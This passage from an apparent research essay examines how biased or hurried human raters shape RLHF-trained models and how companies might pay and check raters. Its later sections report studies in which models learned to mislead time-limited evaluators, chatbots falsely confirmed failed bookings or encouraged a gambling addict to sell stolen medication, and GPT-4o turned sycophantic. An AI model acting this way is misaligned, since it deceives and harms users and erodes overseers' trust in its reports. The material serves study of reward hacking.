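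A bonus of *b* therefore multiplies the odds of a closing reply by exp(*b*/β). If *b* is 0.5 and β is 0.1, the odds rise by a factor of *e*⁵, or about 148. If 5 percent of the original model's replies closed the case, their odds were 1 to 19. Training raises the odds to almost 8 to 1, so about 89 percent of replies close the case. The workers chose closing replies over equally good alternatives only 62 percent of the time.

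Even a bias that would be hard to notice can matter. *Rater State Bias* gives the example of raters who pick outputs with a certain feature 53 percent of the time instead of 50, which creates a reward gap of about 0.12. With β at 0.1, that gap is enough to raise the share of outputs with the feature from 5 percent to 15 percent.

The table shows how the result changes with the strength of the penalty and the mix of raters. In every row, the feature starts in 5 percent of outputs.

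| Raters | β | Factor by which the odds rise | Share of outputs after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| All favour the feature by 0.5 | 0.1 | 148 | 89% |
| All favour the feature by 0.5 | 0.25 | 7.4 | 28% |
| All favour the feature by 0.5 | 1 | 1.6 | 8% |
| Three-quarters favour it by 0.5, one-quarter disfavour it by 0.5 | 0.1 | 12 | 38% |
| Half favour it by 0.5, half disfavour it by 0.5 | 0.1 | 1 | 5% |

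A larger β limits the harm, but it also limits what the system learns from the raters' sound judgments, because a bonus of 0.5 and a real quality difference of 0.5 have the same effect in the formula. The raters' bias can also make clearly worse outputs more common. Suppose closing replies are worse than the others by 0.3. With unbiased ratings and β at 0.1, training would cut their share from 5 percent to about 0.3 percent. With the bonus of 0.5, they have a net advantage of 0.2, and their share rises to 28 percent.

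Opposing leans cancel neatly only when they are equally strong and equally common. Suppose 70 percent of raters favour a feature by 1 and the other 30 percent disfavour it by 4. The average lean is −0.5, but raters still pick the feature in about 52 percent of otherwise equal comparisons, so training makes it more common. The minority's strong dislike has too little effect because raters who already reject the feature almost every time can hardly reject it more often.

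*Distortion of AI Alignment* (Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang, 2025) studies this problem among users who answer honestly but want different things. Fitting a single Bradley–Terry model to their choices gives the preferences of what the paper calls a "mythical" user. Even with unlimited data, a system trained for this user can leave real users much less satisfied on average than the best available system would. In the worst case, under RLHF with a KL limit, this gap grows exponentially with how reliably people pick the output they value more.

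### How far the formula holds

The 89 percent figure is for an ideal case in which the lean is the same in every comparison, the reward model has learned it exactly, training reaches the best possible solution, and outputs with and without the feature are otherwise equally good. The original model also has to produce the feature at least occasionally, because multiplying a probability of zero leaves it at zero.

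When the bonus varies between outputs, its average may not predict whether training makes a behaviour more common. *How RLHF Amplifies Sycophancy* (Shapira, Benadè and Procaccia, 2026) shows that, in the ideal system, a behaviour becomes more common exactly when the average of exp(reward/β) is higher among the original model's outputs that show it than among those that don't. When β is small, a few outputs with very high rewards can dominate this average, so flattering answers could become more common even if most of them score poorly.

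A behaviour can win most of its comparisons and still become less common. Suppose raters compare a closing reply with ten alternatives. They prefer it to each of nine alternatives 60 percent of the time, but to the tenth only 1 percent of the time. The one heavy loss outweighs the nine narrow wins, so the closing reply's reward is below the alternatives' average. If the original model produces the ten alternatives equally often, a small amount of training makes closing replies less common.

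Ferrara and colleagues simulated raters who favoured answers signed with a woman's name by about 1 on the reward scale. DPO raised the probability of such a signature in a small language model from 50 to 96 percent. The ideal formula predicts more than 99.9 percent at a β of 0.1, so training stopped short of the optimum, but the model still acquired a large bias. A separate bias towards names associated with Black Americans raised their probability from 52 to 99 percent. A third of the simulated raters leaned the other way, but the rest favoured these names more strongly.

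The results with real raters were less uniform. In a public dataset, raters favoured longer answers and Markdown formatting about equally strongly. DPO made the small model's answers about a third longer but did not clearly increase its use of Markdown. The strength of a preference in the ratings is therefore a poor guide to how much behaviour will change, although *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* (2025) also links reward models' bias towards surface features to skews in their training data.

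Ferrara and colleagues propose estimating the raters' bias towards a feature separately, so that the trained system doesn't learn it. The method removed 81 to 95 percent of the shift caused by simulated biases. But the developer has to name the feature in advance and decide that the raters' preference for it is a bias.

### Shortcuts are a shared lean

A rater who wants to save effort may judge from a partial reading rather than choose at random. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) used mouse movements to track which words raters read. Raters often decided before finishing the answers, and they skipped more words in the answer they rejected. This may be efficient, since a bad answer can be obvious from its opening lines, but it also makes the ratings depend on what a hurried rater notices first.

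Raters can work even faster by choosing the longer answer without reading either one. Suppose raters prefer a concise reply to a padded one 80 percent of the time when they read both, but they read only half the pairs. If they flip a coin for the rest, the concise reply still wins 65 percent of comparisons. If they pick the longer reply for the rest, the padded reply wins 60 percent. A reward model trained on those ratings ranks the two in the wrong order, and more ratings of the same kind will only make that order look more certain.

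These raters may not like long replies. Like the coin-flippers, they want to save effort, but their errors all favor the longer reply, so training treats them as a shared preference. The shortcut can matter even if raters seldom use it. If they use it on one pair in ten, and long and short replies are otherwise equally good, the long ones win 55 percent of comparisons. With β at 0.1, training then multiplies the odds of a long reply by about seven.

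### When ratings leave something out

Ratings can also omit something that the principal values. If support workers never learn whether a customer found another room, their ratings may not reflect it at all. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models a system that optimises such an incomplete objective. The principal values several attributes of the world, and limited resources force trade-offs between them, but the system's objective rewards only some of these attributes.

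"Consequences of Misaligned AI" proves that if the system settles on a final state, every attribute omitted from its objective ends up at the lowest possible level. Until then, the system can always give up a little more of an omitted attribute to gain something its objective rewards.

One of their examples is a content recommender whose designer values advertising revenue, engagement quality, diversity and community well-being equally. The squares of these four quantities can add up to at most 100. If each starts at 5, their total is 20. A system that maximises only revenue and engagement quality raises each of them to about 7.1 and lets the other two fall to zero. The sum it maximises rises from 10 to about 14, while the total value to the designer falls from 20 to about 14.

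The loss can be arbitrarily large under two further conditions. First, large changes to the world in any direction must eventually become impossible or undesirable. This holds, for instance, if each attribute contributes separately to total value and total resource use, and further gains are worth less and less relative to the resources they use. Second, at least one omitted attribute must be able to fall far enough to do serious damage. The result then applies to any objective that leaves out an attribute, however the system pursues it.

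The proof requires that the objective ignore an attribute completely. In the recommender example, giving diversity and well-being a fifth of the weight of the other two attributes would raise the final total value from 14 to about 16.6. Similarly, support workers who care a little about customers would give them some protection. The theorem also assumes that optimisation continues without limit, whereas a KL penalty keeps a trained system closer to the original model.

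Economists have long known that employers face a similar problem. In a 1991 model by Holmström and Milgrom, workers shift their effort towards the tasks that their employer measures. *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) builds on this model and applies the same reasoning to AI systems whose evaluations cover only part of what people want.

Moderate optimisation may still help. *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models* (2025) shows that, under certain mathematical conditions, the true reward changes direction at most once as optimisation of a flawed objective gets stronger. If it rises at first and then falls, the developer should stop at the peak. But the developer needs some measure of the true reward to find the peak, and the flawed ratings can't provide one.

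Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell suggest either preventing the system from changing the omitted attributes or updating its objective as circumstances change. The travel company could update the objective by regularly checking whether customers book again and adjusting the reward when they don't. In the model, updating guarantees improvement only if the system doesn't waste resources and changes the world slowly enough for the principal to intervene in time.

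## Paying and checking raters: contract models and experiments

If customers stop coming back, the travel company may learn that its system has gone wrong, but it will learn almost nothing about which raters were careless. Liu and colleagues point out that developers mix each rater's labels with other people's, and often with AI-generated data, before training. The company therefore has to judge the ratings themselves, even though it can't see how much effort went into them and many of the comparisons have no right answer.

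### Checking against an expert or a repeat

The usual way to check raters is to have an expert, such as a manager or senior rater, label some of the same pairs and count how often the expert and the rater agree. Suppose the expert and a careful rater each pick the more helpful reply 80 percent of the time. They agree on only 68 percent of pairs, because each sometimes picks the less helpful reply. A rater who reads four pairs in five and flips a coin for the rest agrees with the expert on 64 percent. The company would have to check about 1,100 pairs from each person to catch nine in ten such raters while wrongly accusing only one careful rater in ten.

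Liu and colleagues calculated how well an expert check could work on four real preference datasets. On three of them, telling a fully careful rater from one who is sometimes careless takes roughly 100 to 500 checked items, even if the expert knows exactly how likely a careful person is to pick each answer. The fourth needs far fewer because one answer is usually clearly better. A rater might produce 1,000 ratings a week. If an expert has to repeat several hundred of them, the company might as well hire the expert as the rater, but it would still need a way to check the expert's ratings.

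Liu and colleagues propose showing each rater some pairs twice and counting how often the two answers match. This requires no expert and doesn't penalise a rater for having unusual tastes. If a careful rater contradicts herself on 5 percent of repeats, one who reads only four pairs in five does so on 14 percent, assuming she treats a pair with the same care both times. About 65 repeated pairs are then enough to tell the two apart as reliably as 1,100 expert checks. In their calculations, repeats also did better than expert checks over a wide range of sample sizes, especially on the dataset with the most close calls. However, Liu and colleagues assumed the rate at which careful raters contradict themselves rather than measuring it.

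| How the rater works | Agreement with the expert | Agreement with her own earlier answer |
|---|---|---|
| Reads every pair | 68% | 95% |
| Reads four pairs in five | 64% | 86% |
| Flips a coin every time | 50% | 50% |
| Always picks the longer reply | As often as the expert picks the longer reply | 100% |

When raters see the same pair of replies twice, one who always picks the longer reply is more consistent than an honest rater who reads everything. So is a support worker who reads both drafts and always chooses the one that closes the case. Swapping the order of the replies the second time catches a rater who always clicks on the left one, but neither of these two. An expert's checks might catch them, but a rater can pass those by learning what the expert likes, as the worker does in Prendergast's model.

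### What a gold question can catch

Gold questions avoid the problem of honest disagreement because the company already knows the answer. Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025), in *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, set out two requirements. The answer must be nearly certain, because on a close call the company can't tell a thoughtful choice from a random one. The question must also look like the ordinary items, since a rater who can spot the gold questions can read only those. They recommend using a few dozen to a hundred gold questions, because raters can defeat a system that has too few.

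To find suitable questions with little effort, they rank pairs by how much higher an existing reward model scores one answer than the other, and suggest that experts then screen the top of the list. In most of the six preference datasets they tested, the higher-scored answer was also the recorded preference for more than 90 percent of the pairs in the top tenth.

An experiment tested the second requirement on 90 people recruited through Prolific, an online research platform. Each person compared nine pairs of answers and picked the safer one in each. Two of the nine were gold questions, and anyone who got both right received a bonus worth half the base payment. For half the participants, the gold questions looked like the others, while for the rest they included an instruction to pick a particular answer to get the bonus.

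| Type of gold question | Accuracy on other items, both gold questions right | Accuracy on other items, at least one wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Looks like an ordinary item | 92.2% | 81.1% |
| Contains an instruction | 90.3% | 83.3% |

The disguised questions separated good raters from poor ones somewhat better, with a gap of 11 percentage points compared with 7. But each version had only 45 participants, who each answered seven other questions. Everyone was eligible for a bonus, so the experiment can't show whether the bonus made anyone more careful.

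Gold questions are poor at detecting bias because the company must be certain of their answers, and bias has the most effect on pairs that have no clear answer. Suppose a worker gives case-closing replies a bonus of 0.5 on the reward scale from the previous section. On a gold question where the reply that doesn't close the case is better by 4, her bias lowers her chance of answering correctly only from 98 to 97 percent. On a pair of equally good replies, which the company can't use as a gold question, it raises her chance of choosing the closing reply from 50 to 62 percent.

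### How much checking a bonus needs

Liu and colleagues also model how a company should pay on the basis of these checks. The company announces a payment rule, and the rater then decides what share of items to read carefully. Reading a larger share takes more effort, and each further increase takes at least as much extra effort as the last. She is risk-averse, meaning she prefers a certain payment to an uncertain one with the same average. The company values careful ratings but sees only how many of the checked items passed.

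If the company could observe her care directly, it would pay her a fixed amount for the level it wanted. Because it relies on checks, her pay depends partly on luck, and the company has to pay her extra to accept the risk. The resulting loss shrinks as the company checks more items, at a speed that depends on the payment rule. With a threshold bonus, the rater gets a lump sum if enough of the *n* checked items pass, and the loss shrinks in proportion to

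1 / √(*n* log *n*)

With linear pay, the rater earns the same amount for each checked item that passes, and the loss shrinks in proportion to 1/*n*. No payment rule can make it shrink faster. The table shows the loss under each of the two formulas as a percentage of that rule's loss at 100 checked items.

| Checked items | Remaining loss, threshold bonus | Remaining loss, linear pay |
|---|---|---|
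| 100 | 100% | 100% |
| 200 | 66% | 50% |
| 400 | 44% | 25% |
| 1,000 | 26% | 10% |

A threshold bonus would need about 5,400 checked items to cut the loss to a tenth. But the formulas give only how fast the loss shrinks, so they don't show which rule has the smaller loss at 100 items.

The threshold bonus improves slowly with more checking because the rater adjusts to it. If she were almost certain to get the bonus, she could read slightly fewer items and still be almost certain to get it. She therefore cuts back until she runs a real risk of missing it, and the company has to pay for that risk. Earlier work found much faster improvement, but it assumed that workers could choose only among a few fixed levels of effort. Liu, Cai and colleagues note that linear pay also has a disadvantage, because unlike a threshold, it can't guarantee that a rater's care stays close to a chosen standard.

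The type of check matters as well. If the rater reads a share η of items carefully, each checked item passes with probability

(1 + *c*η) / 2

where *c* is 0.36 for the expert in the earlier example and 0.9 for repeated pairs. The information that each check provides about η is

*c*² / (1 − *c*²η²)

For a rater who reads four out of five items, this is 0.14 for an expert check and 1.68 for a repeated pair. Under linear pay, the company would need about 12 times as many expert checks to reduce the loss to the same level.

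All of these losses come from risk aversion. If raters cared only about their average pay, a company could achieve the ideal result by checking a single item, as long as it could make pay depend strongly enough on that item. Few people who live on such work are likely to accept pay that risky.

Both papers treat low effort as the only problem and don't cover raters who want a different outcome. A support worker with a target for closing tickets may read every draft. She would then count as a perfect rater and earn the full bonus when checked with repeated pairs, even if she favors drafts that help her meet her target.

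To change her ratings, the company would have to compare them with those of someone who has no such target, and pay her enough for agreement to outweigh the target. Suppose that choosing the closing reply saves her effort worth 50 cents. The company checks one rating in 20 against an independent reviewer, who prefers the more helpful reply 80 percent of the time. When he checks a pair, choosing the more helpful reply raises her chance of agreeing with him from 20 to 80 percent. Because he checks only one in 20, it raises her chance of earning a bonus by 3 percentage points. To offset the 50 cents, the company would have to pay about $17 for each agreement. If it checked one rating in five, about $4 would be enough.

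### Experiments with online workers

In *Designing incentives for inexpert raters*, Shaw, Horton and Chen (2011) tested financial and social incentives on workers classifying content in an online labour market. Most of the incentives had little effect on accuracy, but workers did better when the researchers combined a financial incentive with asking them to think about how their peers would respond. Accuracy also varied considerably with task difficulty, and workers in India did worse than those in the United States under every scheme.

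A worker paid for agreeing with her peers has good reason to read the material, because careful readers will often classify it the same way. The result therefore need not conflict with the idea that pay for agreement causes conformity. If workers are comparing two draft replies and everyone expects raters to choose the longer one, a worker no longer has that reason to read them.

Better-designed payments may correct some errors that raters share. *Incentives to Counter Bias in Human Computation* reports experiments in which peer truth serum, a bonus scheme from game theory, corrected such errors and raised accuracy by 80 percent in the best case. Measuring accuracy requires a correct answer, which many comparisons between AI outputs lack.

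Workers can also respond to incentives by having a machine do the task. For *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (2023), Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West asked 44 workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk to summarise abstracts of medical papers. They paid a dollar per summary, expected each to take about four minutes, and warned workers that they would inspect some of the work by hand. To detect machine-written summaries, they trained a classifier on ChatGPT's summaries of the same abstracts and on summaries people had written for an earlier study.

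The classifier labelled 21 of the 46 distinct summaries as machine-written, or 15 with a stricter cut-off. Veselovsky and colleagues therefore estimated that workers had used a language model for 33 to 46 percent of the summaries. The sample was small, and the confidence intervals around those two figures together span 20 to 61 percent. Keystroke records gave the estimate some support. They showed that workers had typed five of the summaries without pasting anything, and the classifier labelled none of those five as machine-written under the stricter cut-off.

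These figures date from June 2023 and are now mainly of historical interest. They also come from a writing task that the researchers chose partly because language models could do it easily, so they don't measure how many raters use AI to compare answers. But a rater can easily paste two replies into a chatbot too, and several OpenAI contractors have lost their jobs for doing so. The chatbot would probably answer most gold questions correctly, especially if the company had chosen them with a reward model, and it would often give the same answer to a repeated pair. The company would then be paying for human judgment but training its system on another AI's preferences.

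### Auditors in Gujarat

The clearest evidence that changing incentives can make biased reports more honest comes from pollution audits. *Truth-Telling by Third-Party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment with the environmental regulator in the Indian state of Gujarat. Highly polluting plants had to submit a yearly audit, but each plant chose and paid its own auditor. Although the regulator could decertify auditors for false reports, plants in the control group paid an average of about 24,000 rupees per audit. This was well below the estimated cost of a proper audit, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements.

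The experiment covered 473 plants, and the researchers randomly assigned about half of them to a new system with four changes:

- The researchers assigned each plant an auditor at random.
- A central fund paid the auditors a flat 45,000 rupees, enough to cover the work.
- Independent engineers made unannounced visits to repeat 20 percent of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks.
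- In the second year, the most accurate half of the auditors earned 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

Under the old system, 29 percent of audits falsely reported a reading as within the legal limit, and many of these false readings fell just below it. The new system reduced false reports of compliance by 23 percentage points, or about 80 percent. Some audit firms worked under both systems at once and reported more truthfully under the new one, so a different choice of auditors can't explain the improvement.

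About six months after the last audits, average pollution was also 0.21 standard deviations lower in the treatment group, with most of the reduction at the dirtiest plants. Duflo and colleagues think the plants cut pollution because they expected the regulator to receive more reliable reports. Few studies of reporting incentives measure the effects on both the reports and the outcome that people care about.

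Duflo and colleagues introduced the changes as a package, so their experiment can't show how much each one contributed. They do report non-experimental evidence that the accuracy payments helped in the second year. They also argue that the changes depend on one another. Without repeat measurements, for example, a plant could still bribe a well-paid auditor, and if plants still chose their auditors, auditors could still win work by being known as lenient.

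An AI company could copy much of this. It could have people with no stake in the result repeat a random sample of ratings, and tie raters' pay to how closely their ratings match the repeated ones. It could also pay for the time careful rating takes, since raters otherwise have a reason to skip the work. Random assignment and central payment would matter most where the party being rated hires the rater, as when a developer pays an outside firm to assess its own model.

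Those two changes would do little to improve the support worker's ratings, because she is under pressure to clear a queue rather than to keep a client. The nearest equivalent to Gujarat's reform would be to remove her target for closing tickets, or to have people without such a target do the rating.

Ratings are also harder to check than pollution reports. A second engineer can measure the same chimney and get nearly the same number, so one visit can provide strong evidence that a report was false. If a second rater prefers the other reply, that is only weak evidence that the first rating was false.

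### Ratings without a settled preference

Better pay can't make a rater report a preference she doesn't have. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Human Preferences in RLHF is a Social Science Problem*, argue that people often give ratings without having a stable opinion. They draw on decades of survey research, including a 1964 study in which many people gave essentially unrelated answers when asked the same political question months apart.

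In the PRISM dataset, people scored chatbot responses from 1 to 100. When the same person rated two very similar items, the scores differed by at least 15 points about 20 percent of the time. One person gave the reply "Hi there! How can I help you today?" scores of 10, 50 and 100 on different occasions.

Ghafouri and colleagues then examined 44 cases in which someone had given clearly different scores to the same response. They judged that the person had no real preference in 25 cases (57 percent). In another 14, the person seemed to have formed an opinion on the spot, for instance by treating a neutral answer about a celebrity as balanced once and evasive another time. They attributed four cases to confusion or careless reading and one to a real but unsettled view.

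The 57 percent covers only cases that were already inconsistent, so it doesn't estimate how many ratings overall lack a preference. It also depends on the researchers' own reading of each case. They classified all 18 inconsistencies about greetings and similar small talk as showing no preference, because they thought nobody could plausibly have a stable preference about such exchanges.

A second dataset, PluriHarms, contains ratings of how harmful requests are, from 0 to 100. Ghafouri and colleagues identified three pairs of requests that they considered to have the same meaning. In 16.7 percent of 281 comparisons, the same person's ratings of the two requests differed by more than 30 points. One person gave 100 to a request for help overriding a nuclear reactor's controls and 0 to a differently worded version.

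Ghafouri and colleagues argue that these raters were not simply careless, because PluriHarms had already excluded people who failed attention checks, and the remaining raters handled unambiguous items sensibly. This rules out raters who were completely inattentive, but it is weaker evidence against selective effort, because someone who skims can pass an easy check and still miss that two technical requests mean the same thing. A direct test would be to pay some raters more for careful work and see whether they contradict themselves less often. If so, effort would be at least part of the explanation.

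Whatever the cause, these results make repeated pairs harder to use as a measure of effort. Liu and colleagues' main calculations of how well payment rules work assume that a careful rater contradicts herself on only 1 percent of repeats. The scores in PRISM and PluriHarms don't translate directly into choices between two answers, but they suggest that the true rate may be much higher for some content. A company that paid for consistency could then penalise honest uncertainty, and raters could protect their income by following a simple rule such as choosing the longer answer.

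Selecting consistent raters can also change what a system learns. In PluriHarms, the more consistent half of raters gave harm scores about 13 points higher on average than the less consistent half. The scale may explain some of this gap, since a person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent. Demographic, political and psychological characteristics explained almost none of the differences in consistency, so a company could not easily screen for consistency in advance. But if it dropped inconsistent raters after checking their work, it could train its system to treat more requests as harmful without intending to.

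## Experiments that train language models on flawed approval

Bad ratings harm people only if a system learns from them. Since 2024, several research teams have tested what language models learn from flawed approval by training them on approval that the teams knew differed from a better measure of success. The models usually learned to win approval, sometimes without getting better at the task. However, in most of these experiments the raters had too little time or information rather than a reason to misreport, and researchers dispute the best-known result.

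### Approval under a time limit

Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested whether RLHF makes a model better at a task or only better at convincing people that it has succeeded. They used two small models, each with about 7 billion parameters. Llama 2 chose between two answers to a question about a long story and argued for its choice. DeepSeek-Coder wrote programs to solve problems from a benchmark. The benchmark had about 34 tests per problem, and a program counted as correct only if it passed all of them.

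Neither model's training reward measured correctness directly. For the story questions, one reward model was trained on the judgments of people who had evaluated similar arguments without a time limit. Another was trained on data from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare answers from two models. For the programs, the reward depended on passing the two easiest tests. Wen and colleagues chose this rule because the programmers in their pilot study mostly checked code with a few simple tests. The reward's correlation with evaluators' verdicts was 0.59, almost as high as the correlation of 0.63 between evaluators.

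To measure the effect on people, the researchers hired 35 freelancers, who had three minutes to judge each answer to the story questions, and 10 students, who had ten minutes to judge each program. The evaluators didn't know whether an output came from the model before or after RLHF.

| Task and training reward | Rise in approval | Wrong outputs approved before RLHF | Wrong outputs approved after RLHF |
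|---|---|---|---|
| Story questions, reward from judged arguments | 6.0 points | 41.0% | 65.1% |
| Story questions, reward from Chatbot Arena | 9.4 points | 46.7% | 70.2% |
| Programs, reward from two easy tests | 14.3 points | 29.6% | 47.9% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three cases. In the first, evaluators' overall error rate rose from 43 to 58.5 percent, which is worse than guessing. They don't seem to have tried less hard, since they used the full three minutes on the story questions both before and after RLHF and spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs. That model's wrong programs were harder to read, and some passed every test an evaluator wrote but failed most of the benchmark's tests. On the story questions, RLHF made the model's arguments more consistent and its invented evidence more convincing.

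Wen and colleagues also trained models with correctness itself as the reward. These models became more accurate, and their wrong outputs misled evaluators far less often. This suggests that the flawed reward, rather than reinforcement learning in general, caused the problem.

The evaluators earned $3 for a correct verdict on a story question and $1.50 for a wrong one, so their pay did not create a gap between their interests and those the model should serve. A bigger bonus would not have given them time to read the whole story. Their verdicts were also used only after training, to measure its results.

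A speed target at work could produce similar mistakes. A support worker who spends half a minute on each draft because she wants to clear her queue will miss much the same things as one who has only half a minute. Only the first case is an incentive gap, but a system trained on either worker's ratings could pick up the same habits. The experiment is therefore relevant to what a system might learn from hurried raters, though it doesn't show that anyone would choose to hurry.

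### A dispute over missing text

A fault in the experiment may explain much of the result on story questions. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, Chandna, Fluri and Carroll (2026) report that the experiment's code cut each story to fewer than 500 tokens, or word fragments, although the stories averaged about 5,000. They had GPT-4o compare the full and shortened versions, and in 86 to 88 percent of cases it rated the shortened story as having too little information to answer the question.

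The model had little chance of learning to give correct answers because the reward models never saw the stories and could score only how plausible an argument sounded. When Chandna and colleagues repeated the original training, their models gave the same letter, either A or B, about 98 percent of the time.

They then replaced Llama 2 with the newer Llama 3.1, gave the full story to both the model and the reward model, and prompted the model to reason before answering. Accuracy rose from 49 to 72 percent during training, compared with about 50 percent at the end of the original experiment. When they shortened the stories again but kept the other changes, accuracy stayed close to chance. It did not fall as the reward rose, although it had done so when they repeated the original training. The missing text thus accounts for most of the difference in accuracy, while the fall seems to have depended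 on the older model or how they prompted it.

The critique by Chandna and colleagues is also limited, because they tested only the reward model based on Chatbot Arena and didn't repeat the human study. A model can become more accurate overall while its remaining errors become more convincing, and only human evaluators could show whether that happened here.

Their objection to the programming result is also weaker. The experiment's code cut off roughly a third of the problem descriptions and limited programs to 384 tokens, which may have encouraged the model to write dense, unreadable programs. But in a longer version of the critique, *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF*, they write that they would be somewhat surprised if these faults explained most of the effect on programs.

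That version includes a reply from the original team, who argue that popular training software often truncates text, and that hiding the story from the reward model imitates people who have no time to check a long document. The second argument has some merit, since hurried raters judge partly by how an answer sounds, but it doesn't justify hiding most of the story from the model that has to answer the question. The original paper mentioned neither the truncation nor the reward model's lack of access to the story, and presented its method as standard RLHF. Its results on story questions are better evidence of what can happen when neither the model nor the reward model can identify the correct answer than of what RLHF usually does.

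### Simulated users who reward bad advice

Developers can also train chatbots on user feedback. Williams, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback*, simulated this with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small chat model that already had safety training. Another language model played the user and rated each response from 1 to 10. The researchers counted the highest-rated sixteenth of conversations as thumbs-up and the lowest-rated sixteenth as thumbs-down. They trained the chatbot on both groups, collected new conversations with the updated version and repeated the process.

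They tested four situations:

- Users tempted by habits such as gambling or drinking gave high ratings to encouragement.
- Users asked the chatbot to book a ticket with a tool that always failed. They couldn't see the failure, and gave low ratings if the chatbot admitted it.
- Users unsure whether to try something harmful had a good experience if they did it, which could raise their later ratings.
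- Users asking political questions gave high ratings to agreement.

The outside measure was usually another model's judgment of whether the chatbot's behaviour was harmful. In the third situation, the researchers could also record whether the simulated user took the harmful action.

Harmful behaviour increased in all four situations, often within a few rounds of training. One trained chatbot told a pharmacist with a gambling addiction that it was reasonable to take medication from her pharmacy and sell it. In the booking task, the chatbot learned to say that a failed booking had succeeded. The researchers saw similar increases when they trained Gemma 2 models of up to 27 billion parameters.

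In these runs, every user gave exploitable feedback. In further runs of the first situation, only 2 percent of users rewarded harmful encouragement, while the rest rewarded good advice. The chatbot still learned to encourage harmful behavior in the 2 percent, and it behaved appropriately with nearly everyone else. It could tell the groups apart because some users' profiles described them as gullible or dependent on the chatbot.

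In one variant, half the users were susceptible, and the two groups' profiles differed only in whether the person liked red or blue. The chatbot learned to use this arbitrary clue to tell the groups apart. In another variant, users in both groups began with identical messages, so the chatbot had to work out who was susceptible during the conversation. It then made more mistakes, behaving harmfully in 75 percent of conversations with susceptible users and 20 percent of those with other users.

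These results show that good ratings don't always dilute bad ones. A small group's preferences have little effect on the average reward when a system can't tell raters apart, but when it can, that group's approval may determine how the system behaves with them. Suppose one of the travel company's 50 support teams has a target for closing cases. A drafting system that knows which team is handling a case could learn to close cases for that team alone, and the company's overall figures would barely change.

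Williams and colleagues point out that this is less likely with paid annotators, because a model usually has no information about who will rate it. The main exception is when annotators hold the conversations themselves. Workplace software could be another if it records which employee or team is using it.

Adding ordinary safety data did little to reduce harmful encouragement, even when it made up 75 percent of the training data. Using another model to remove harmful conversations before training worked better in some situations. With this filtering, the chatbot in the booking task stopped lying about failed bookings but learned to talk users out of booking instead.

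Standard tests for flattery and toxicity were also of little help, often showing no change after training and showing none when only 2 percent of users were susceptible. The added safety data improved some scores without removing the harmful behaviour, so a developer relying on those tests might have thought the safeguard had worked.

The gambling case is closer to an incentive gap than anything in Wen and colleagues' experiment. The gambler approves of encouragement because he wants to gamble, not because he lacks information, and a responsible developer would reject the same response. The booking task is different because users would probably stop rewarding false confirmations if they could see that the tool had failed.

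But these users were simulated, and the researchers had instructed some of them to reward harmful responses. Williams and colleagues acknowledge that parts of the set-up were unrealistic and say they wanted to show that such behaviour can emerge, not how often it does. They cite cost and ethical concerns as their reasons for not training on feedback from real people.

### Ratings before the outcome is known

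A user may approve of advice simply because its consequences are not yet clear. *RLHS* (2025) tested this by using DPO to train one version of Llama-3-8B on immediate feedback and another on feedback that accounted for some of what happened afterwards. People then used the models in a marketplace task.

| | Immediate feedback | Feedback with hindsight |
|---|---|---|
| Users' satisfaction after learning the outcome | 2.65 | 3.71 |
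| Link between immediate ratings and actual benefit | Not significant (p = 0.47) | Significant (p = 0.0005) |

Before learning the outcome, users gave the version trained on immediate feedback an average score of 3.74, slightly above the average for the version trained with hindsight. Their satisfaction dropped by more than a point after they learned the outcome. Users of the version trained with hindsight benefited significantly more.

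This is good evidence that the quality of feedback can affect the people a system serves, because the researchers trained separate models on different feedback and measured outcomes for real users. However, the feedback differed in what it took into account. The travel company could make a similar change by collecting ratings only after workers knew whether the customer had found another room. That would help workers who had misjudged the customer's needs, but it might not help those who preferred the shorter reply because of their target.

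### Biases that come with good writing

Training can also amplify a bias that raters notice and don't want. Hahm, Hadfield-Menell and Lee (2026), in *Alignment Tampering*, studied models whose better-written answers also tended to contain a bias, such as promotion of a brand. Raters chose these answers for their quality, and training made both the good writing and the bias more common. The bias didn't become more common when biased and unbiased answers were equally good.

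Existing safeguards could reduce the bias only by making the models less useful. Hahm and colleagues deliberately created the link between bias and quality, and they leave open whether it arises in ordinary training.

The raters in this case had no reason to favour the bias, so changing their pay would not have removed it. Similarly, if the travel company's system increasingly produced replies that close the case, managers might blame the workers' targets, when the cause could be that the original model wrote those replies better than its offers of further help. To tell these explanations apart, the company would need to compare replies of similar quality.

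### The withdrawn GPT-4o update

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, a model then used in ChatGPT, that made it flatter users and agree with them too readily. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports that the model also validated people's doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act impulsively. The company finished releasing the update on April 25 and began withdrawing it on April 28. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, OpenAI's first statement on the withdrawal.

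The update added a training reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that this and other changes together weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting flattery. The company also acknowledges that user feedback can favour agreeable answers. In its first statement, it said it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" (quoted in Willison, 2025).

A few expert testers warned OpenAI that the model's behaviour seemed slightly wrong, but the company's release process had no specific test for flattery. The other evaluations looked good, and users in a small trial liked the new version, so OpenAI released it.

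The trial measured success partly by the same kind of thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings used in training, so it could not independently check the training. Testing a reward model only on held-back ratings from the same raters has the same weakness.

In this case, users rated answers to their own questions, so the raters were also the people the answers were meant to help. What they liked at the time differed from what OpenAI wanted the model to do, which its published guidelines describe. Some users might have agreed with OpenAI on reflection, but their ratings recorded only their immediate reactions.

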